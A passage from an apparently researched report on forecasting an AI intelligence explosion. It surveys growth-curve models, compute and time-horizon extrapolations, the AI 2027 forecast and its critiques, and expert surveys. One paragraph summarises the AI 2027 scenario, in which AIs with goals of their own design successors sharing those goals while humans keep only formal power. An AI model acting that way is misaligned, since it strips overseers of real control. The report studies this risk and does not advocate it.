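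The year 2045 is therefore when the trend passes a level that Kurzweil chose. If intelligence doubled every year, choosing a millionfold increase instead of a billionfold one would bring the date forward by about ten years. The date also depends on a new method arriving each time an old one reaches its limits, which past replacements make plausible but don't guarantee.

### Roodman's random histories

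David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the method on a sounder statistical footing. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from 10,000 BC, when perhaps 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. Informally, his equation is

growth rate of y = s · y^B + δ + random shock

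where y is output, s and δ are constants, and B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Because each one affects everything after it, the same equation can produce very different histories. In one simulation output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000.

Roodman estimates B at 0.55. Starting from output in 2019, the equation gives a median explosion year of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. That range describes uncertainty about the median and assumes the equation is right.

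| Change to the data | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Early output much lower or much higher | 2043 to 2050 |
| Starting a million years ago | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population instead of output | 2175 |
| Stopping in 2000 | 2031 |

The date hardly depends on the doubtful early figures, which answers one of the main complaints about this method. The last row is more damaging, because adding nineteen years of data made the predicted date of the explosion sixteen years later. The economy had grown more slowly than the equation predicted. A smooth curve with B at 0.55 that becomes vertical in 2047 implies growth of about 6.7 percent in 2020, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year.

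The equation also models income per person poorly. When Roodman fitted it to data for France, his stand-in for the world's most productive economies, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BC.

Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable, and he doesn't expect infinite output. The instability could end in a crash. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth deplete them, output shot up and then collapsed. We can't tell from a record of accelerating growth whether growth will keep accelerating or end in a crash.

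### Other shapes for the same past

Sandberg's survey lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". The models behind them use several types of curve, and each curve type gives a different sort of date.

| Shape | Assumption | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Machine intelligence rises steadily past a fixed human level | The crossing point |
| Logistic curve | Knowledge approaches a ceiling | The moment of fastest growth |
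| Hyperbola | The growth rate rises with size | The vertical line |
| Double exponential | The growth rate rises exponentially | A level that the forecaster chooses |
| Series of exponentials | Each economic era doubles faster than the last | The start of the next era |

The last shape comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Roodman reports that Hanson suggested output in the next era would double in a matter of days. Some models switch between shapes. In Rein Taagepera's model, which links population, technology and resources, growth starts out hyperbolic. If resources run short first, population levels off and probably declines, but if population becomes large while resources last, its growth becomes doubly exponential.

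Over a limited period, different curves can fit the same data about equally well. For example, a logistic curve looks exponential while it is far below its ceiling. A good fit to past growth is therefore weak evidence of how growth will continue.

### Could AI restore the broken link?

The historical curves use no data about AI. Much of their appeal is that a forecaster doesn't have to guess how AI will work or how hard it will be to build, and Roodman recommends the long record as a check on forecasts that rely on such details. But this also means that developments in AI can change the predicted dates only through their effect on population or output.

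Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity, and that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. Roodman illustrates how powerful this would be with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If reinvestment doubles all four inputs, output rises to 4, because better technology multiplies what the other inputs produce. Reinvesting at the same rate then triples the inputs, and output reaches 36. This works only if labour grows along with output, which stopped happening when richer families had fewer children. AI could make it happen again, since a richer economy can buy more chips and run more AI workers. Sandberg likewise concludes that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied.

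This is a good reason to think that acceleration could resume, and Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has already returned as a hypothesis about software. But resumed acceleration wouldn't restore any of the old dates. If AI restored the link in 2030, with output growing at 3 percent a year and B still at 0.55, the curve would become vertical after 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, in 2091 rather than 2047.

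Even the 2091 date depends on the old exponent still applying. That exponent describes a world in which it takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a new researcher, whereas a company can start another copy of an AI as soon as it has a free chip. An explosion could therefore come much earlier, or it might not happen at all if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. To choose between these possibilities, a forecaster needs to know when AI will be able to replace researchers and how fast research will go afterwards, but population and output figures contain almost no information about either.

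## Dates from computing power and from the tasks AI can do

A forecaster who wants to date an intelligence explosion from evidence about AI itself needs a measurable quantity that is rising steadily and an estimate of how far it has to rise. Older forecasting models use the computing power needed for a human-level AI, while newer ones use the length of the tasks AI can complete or how much AI speeds up the people who build it.

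### Computing power and the brain

In the first models, forecasters estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, then worked out when a computer that fast would be affordable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews the resulting forecasts. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil predicted 2029 in 1999. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

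A fast enough computer still needs the right software, so Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. It measured effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. Its median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

The arithmetic behind such a date is simple. If the required AI needs F times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

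t = log F / log g

If F is a million and g is ten, the wait is six years. If F is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, the wait is three years or nine. If F is still a million but g is only three, the wait is almost thirteen years. While growth is fast, a forecaster can therefore get a usable date even from a very inaccurate estimate of the brain's computing power.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, kept this method and added research automation. They divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20 percent of them to all of them. Each newly automated task speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster and makes the estimated date earlier. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people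 can, while GATE gives 2034.

Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson's model assumed. With newer data, the model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, especially compared with what most people would have said at the time. But Moravec's first predicted date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived yet, so at most those two still look reasonable.

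### How much compute did today's models take?

A compute model also requires figures for the computation used to train existing AI, which companies usually keep secret. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the number. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10²⁶ operations would occupy 29,000 chips for about 100 days.

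backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there notes that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Consistent with this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁶ in about 15 months. At the threefold rate that Ho and Whitfill used for language models, it would take 25 months.

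Training efficiency may not improve at a single rate, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher who compared algorithms only on small models would miss most of that gain. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale only slightly weakens the case for a software explosion, since companies probably measure their progress every few months.

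Anyone who overestimates the compute used for recent models will attribute gains from software to chips, and will then expect too large a slowdown when growth in the chip supply slows. McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research and development.

Smaller training runs would also be harder to stop. backslashN says that proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and worries that developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Anthropic has responded to a similar problem in domestic law. IT之家 reports that since June the company has supported regulating large developers' models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold it backed before.

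### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The AI Futures Project now prefers to estimate the required compute from AI's test results. Its original model relied on METR's time horizon, which METR measures as follows:

1. It collects software tasks of very different lengths.
2. Skilled people do the tasks while METR times them. For some tasks it only estimates the time.
3. An AI attempts the same tasks.
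4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the AI's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

That length is the 50 percent time horizon. METR also reports a stricter 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. Both are measured by how long the task takes a person, and the AI may finish it much sooner.

In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, a 2026 interview with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the latest 50 percent horizon was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two hours a year earlier, which implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. METR's original report found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months for the last part of that period.

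Progress on other measures sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, and METR's horizon 40 percent faster that October. Both changes came roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures and tested each curve on data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. These results are good evidence that progress became faster, but a new training method could cause a single jump in speed without making progress keep accelerating.

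METR's test is also becoming too easy. *My picture of the present in AI* describes it as mostly saturated for the 50 percent horizon, which means the best models now succeed on too many of its tasks for it to distinguish between them. Replacing it is expensive, because somebody has to write tasks that take weeks and pay experts to do them.

The result also depends heavily on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check with few resources, and a third to a half as long on tasks picked at random from an AI company's own work. A 14-hour horizon would therefore become 280 hours on the easily checked tasks and five to seven hours on the company's tasks, which matter more for an intelligence explosion.

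The human times are also imperfect because METR counts only people who finished. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, points out that a task one person in 10,000 can do in an hour would count as a one-hour task.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. No measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether lengthening the horizon from one hour to two is as large an improvement as lengthening it from 100 hours to 200. The horizon may grow exponentially in hours without AI improving exponentially. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting only when the horizon will reach a certain length, but they then have to decide which length matters.

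### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence about a year later. Company leaders and officials see signs that the AI has goals of its own, and vote on whether to slow down. In the ending the project considers more likely, they carry on. The intelligence explosion, which began under human direction, then becomes self-sustaining as the AIs design successors that share their goals. People still formally approve decisions but have little real power.

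The forecast behind the story had four steps:

1. Choose the time horizon at which AI becomes a "superhuman coder", meaning that it matches a workforce with 30 copies of every human coder, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. Lifland chose ten years and a colleague chose six weeks, both for the 80 percent horizon.
2. Extend METR's trend from its level at the time, about 15 minutes, to the chosen horizon.
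3. Bring the date forward to allow for AI's help with research.
4. For each later milestone, estimate how long people would take without AI and divide by the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people three years takes about seven months at five times the speed.

The second step depends on the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45 percent weight to an exponential curve, where every doubling takes the same amount of time, and 45 percent to a superexponential one, where each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. He expects that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones.

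### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this forecast, mainly of its superexponential curve. If the first doubling of the horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whatever its initial length.

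The table shows how much this matters. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | just under 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, making the starting AI 60 billion times worse delays a superhuman coder by only eight months. When a Reddit user made the same change in the group's own simulation, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

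METR's data aren't enough to tell which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 data points, and both matched the past almost equally well. For 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a few months. titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had sped up research by about two thirds since 2022. One of the forecasters had put the figure at 3 to 30 percent.

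Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix them. Lifland also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. titotal offered none and instead recommended plans that would work under many timelines.

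People have to plan with some view of the future, but that doesn't make the curve better supported. Lifland later said on AXRP that forecasters would have to rely on intuition until they agreed on a trend and on what its levels mean.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project replaced the forecast in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the modeled effect of AI's help with research. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, even as ideas got harder to find. Another year came from including the chips needed for experiments, a year from slower growth in chips and staff, and a year from new estimates of the trend.

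The group says changes to the model moved its views more than new evidence did. titotal had made much the same complaint about the original model.

The new AI Futures Model has three stages:

1. **Coding.** AI improves until it is an "automated coder", which a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.
2. **Research.** AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers unnecessary.
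3. **Explosion.** AI does all the research on its successors. The stage can end in superintelligence, or progress can fizzle out and wait for more chips.

Automated coding can't cause a very fast explosion by itself, because a company soon has more code than its chips can run. Lifland recalls that, in the model, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about fifteenfold. The fastest explosions depend on better research taste, because it lets a company learn more from each experiment.

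Suppose making software ten times as efficient also makes an AI's research taste five times as good, and the next tenfold gain requires four times as much accumulated research. Progress then accelerates, because taste improves faster than research gets harder. If the next gain required six times as much research, progress from better taste alone would slow down. This comparison is the model's version of the condition that r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1.

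With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improves. But the settings are so uncertain that the doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years.

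The date of the first milestones still depends heavily on the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* tried a horizon that doubles every month, and the model gave a superhuman AI researcher in January 2027. The article also noted that the doubling time could get longer or shorter.

### Working through the uplift model

By August 2026, the group preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People disagree less about how much coding uplift it would provide.

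In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. If uplift is U₀ now, has to reach U*, and the excess over 1 doubles every D months, the wait is

t = D · log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1, and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates imply that an automated coder arrives in May 2028.

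| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 months | March 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Lowering the estimate of present uplift from 2 to 1.2 delays the date by only a year, because the excess over 1 is then a fifth as large and a fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its method made these figures too low. Even an uplift of 1.04 delays the date by less than two years.

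The doubling time matters more and has weaker support. In surveys of Anthropic staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the company's trend, and then to five months because colleagues thought uplift was growing more slowly.

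Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always overstate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time calculated from the surveys is still correct. If they overstate it more as the tools become more impressive, the true doubling time is longer.

When AI makes coding faster, overall AI progress speeds up by much less, because coding is only one part of the work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

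The August update added a forecast based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo got about the same dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. However, the same person chose the settings for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views, although they mostly tried not to look at the results first.

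### How the dates have moved

In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Brendan Halstead published his first estimates in August. The milestone differs between rows, so the table shows the direction of these shifts better than their exact size.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat later than 2027, for human-level AI | 2030, for a superhuman coder | |
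| December 2025 | Late 2029, for an automated coder | Mid-2032, for an automated coder | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, for an automated coder | Earlier by a similar amount | |
| August 2026 | 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Little changed | 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher | 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher |

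In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months because new models had continued the fast trend (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, a judgment based on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him rather than on a measurement.

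The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

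They then ran the model again and kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

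Most of these methods use either data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

*AI 2027* has done better than many critics expected, though how well depends on the measure. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75 percent. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's boost to research was only 17 percent of the predicted amount, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had pulled the average up. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

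By November, the authors calculated that AI's effect on progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily fast during 2026, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, offers another explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't yet good enough, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

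If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should level off at about twice its old rate, as OpenAI's did, and the November forecasts are too early. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the pace should keep rising through 2027.

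## What experts and forecasters expect, and how far to trust them

Forecasting models depend on assumptions that someone has to choose, such as how much faster coding must get before AI can replace engineers. Survey respondents instead estimate dates directly. AI researchers and forecasters have given dates ranging from next year to the next century, partly because they were answering different questions.

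### What AI researchers said in 2023

The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. In one question, respondents judged how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster.

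In 2023, 299 researchers rated how likely the argument that feedback could cause an intelligence explosion was to be correct. Their median answer was 41 to 60 percent, the same as in 2016 and 2022. Yet in all three years the median researcher gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after reaching human level. These answers are compatible, since the argument is only that feedback could cause an explosion.

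Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 26 percent of respondents in 2016 gave the argument a 20 percent chance or less of being right, and 12 percent gave it more than 80 percent.

AI Impacts asked researchers about timing in two ways. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should be nearly the same, but they are 69 years apart, which suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast and answered based on whatever the question brought to mind.

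These answers are now old. AI Impacts published a reanalysis of them in December 2024 and a guide to its methods in October 2025, but its blog listed no newer round by January 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone could hold that policy view without expecting an intelligence explosion soon.

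### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues questioned fewer people but let them explain their answers. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewer described an intelligence explosion that eventually needs no human intervention, and asked the researchers whether they expected one and which parts they doubted.

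Only two of the 25 people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, most often the limited supply of computing power. But 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least 11 must have both raised such doubts and named this risk.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. They disagreed on timing. One company researcher planned around METR's time horizon, which seemed to be doubling every four months, and thought AI might need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. At that rate, AI would reach the milestone around spring 2027.

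Many participants expected people to keep control of high-level decisions for a while and then lose it. A professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. The company researcher with the METR calendar thought that human time would stop limiting progress once models could judge their own answers. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is also where the agents in the research-paper experiment did worst.

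### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

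- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

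News reports often leave out the condition. If it has an 80 percent chance of holding this century, the overall odds reach 50 percent only when the conditional odds reach 62.5 percent, around 2057 on the experts' figures.

The question also isn't about an intelligence explosion. AI could automate AI research and start one while it was still worse than a good lawyer at some legal work. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so some members may have changed their minds.

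In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller survey that did ask about acceleration, questioning eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Cunningham and colleagues report that the respondents saw an 8 to 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The sample is very small, but a tripled growth rate is much closer to an intelligence explosion than the arrival of AGI is.

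### Three forecasts with reasons

Individual forecasters can explain what would change their minds, but a median comes with no such explanation. Jack Clark of Anthropic, for example, gave about a 60 percent chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30 percent for 2027. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that AI has become very good at the incremental engineering behind most progress in the field. On a test of reproducing published research, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On a harder test of refining small language models, AI systems reached 25 to 28 percent by April 2026, compared with 51 percent for human teams.

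Clark did not expect a frontier model that can train its own successor to appear in 2027, because AI had not yet shown much creativity. If none has appeared by the end of 2028, he would conclude that present methods have a fundamental flaw that people will have to fix. Such a model would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, since its successor might be only slightly better.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027.

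The main reason was mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Patel accepts Ord's observation that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, while mathematicians want to understand things. A friend of his at an AI company argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

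This is a good argument for expecting many small improvements soon, but a weaker one for expecting full automation, because AI research has fewer reliable automatic checks than mathematics.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped develop the statistical methods for estimating r, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a "10-20%" chance that an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, can keep the feedback going through many tenfold improvements.

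Erdil has also moved towards earlier dates. In 2025 he appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

### Wording

Small changes in how a question is asked can change the answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, cites the institute's 2023 survey on human extinction. When people gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. When they filled in the X in "1 in X" and were shown examples of other unlikely events, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

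The same post describes a different problem with the institute's AI panel. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23 percent, as the chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23 percent if every panellist were certain that progress would be moderate and expected 23 percent of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected the report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

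The 2026 question about AGI is better because its answer is a probability. But it is still about what panellists will say, so a panel that is slow to recognise AGI would make the date later without any change in AI.

### Who answers, and what they gain

Publishing papers about AI doesn't make someone an expert on its future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts with strong technical skills had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. People who decline to take part in a study may also differ from those who agree. In the letter for their 2012 and 2013 survey, Bostrom and Müller warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody replied (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). Field and colleagues interviewed about one in seven of the people they invited, and recruited ten of their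 25 interviewees through personal recommendations and professional contacts.

Company staff see unreleased models and internal data, so they may notice acceleration first. They also have money and careers at stake, and their employers can raise more money by promising dramatic progress. Some of Field's participants added that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics face pressures too. One feared that colleagues would treat anyone who discussed an intelligence explosion as "a bit of a crackpot".

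Self-interest doesn't explain everything company staff say. Somebody who only wanted to attract investors would have little reason to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, the summer 2026 open letter on controlling the pace of AI, though its warning about losing control also makes the companies' products sound powerful. The signatories said it was hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress. That is the most important part of the forecast, and even sincere insiders may know little about it.

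### Past accuracy

Forecasters have often expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and this happened about a year later.

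The panel's forecast in spring 2026 was also too slow. Its experts expected the best 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

One surprise is weak evidence, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 times. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence that these groups underestimate AI, at least in mathematics and software. But people remember surprises more than accurate forecasts, and some forecasts have done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. It deliberately oversimplifies by describing the forecasters as junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040.

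None of these results directly tests a forecast of an intelligence explosion. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending a trend and still be wrong about whether AI will change the trend.

### Scoring a forecast without an agreed event

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things people may mean by "timelines", including the date when an AI with certain abilities exists, the date when people effectively no longer take part in the research, and the date after which human decisions no longer matter. Recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, so two observers watching the same events could disagree about whether an explosion had begun.

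A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an AI trains its successor by the end of 2028 but progress doesn't accelerate, Clark's 60 percent would score 0.16 and Erdil's 20 percent would score 0.04, so both would have done well. But a judge who counts the successor itself as the start of an explosion would give Erdil 0.64.

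### Why an average would mean little

| Forecast | Made | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| METR pilot | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 8–20% by 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if this century |
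| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An explosion produces AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | The same | Above 50% before 2029 |

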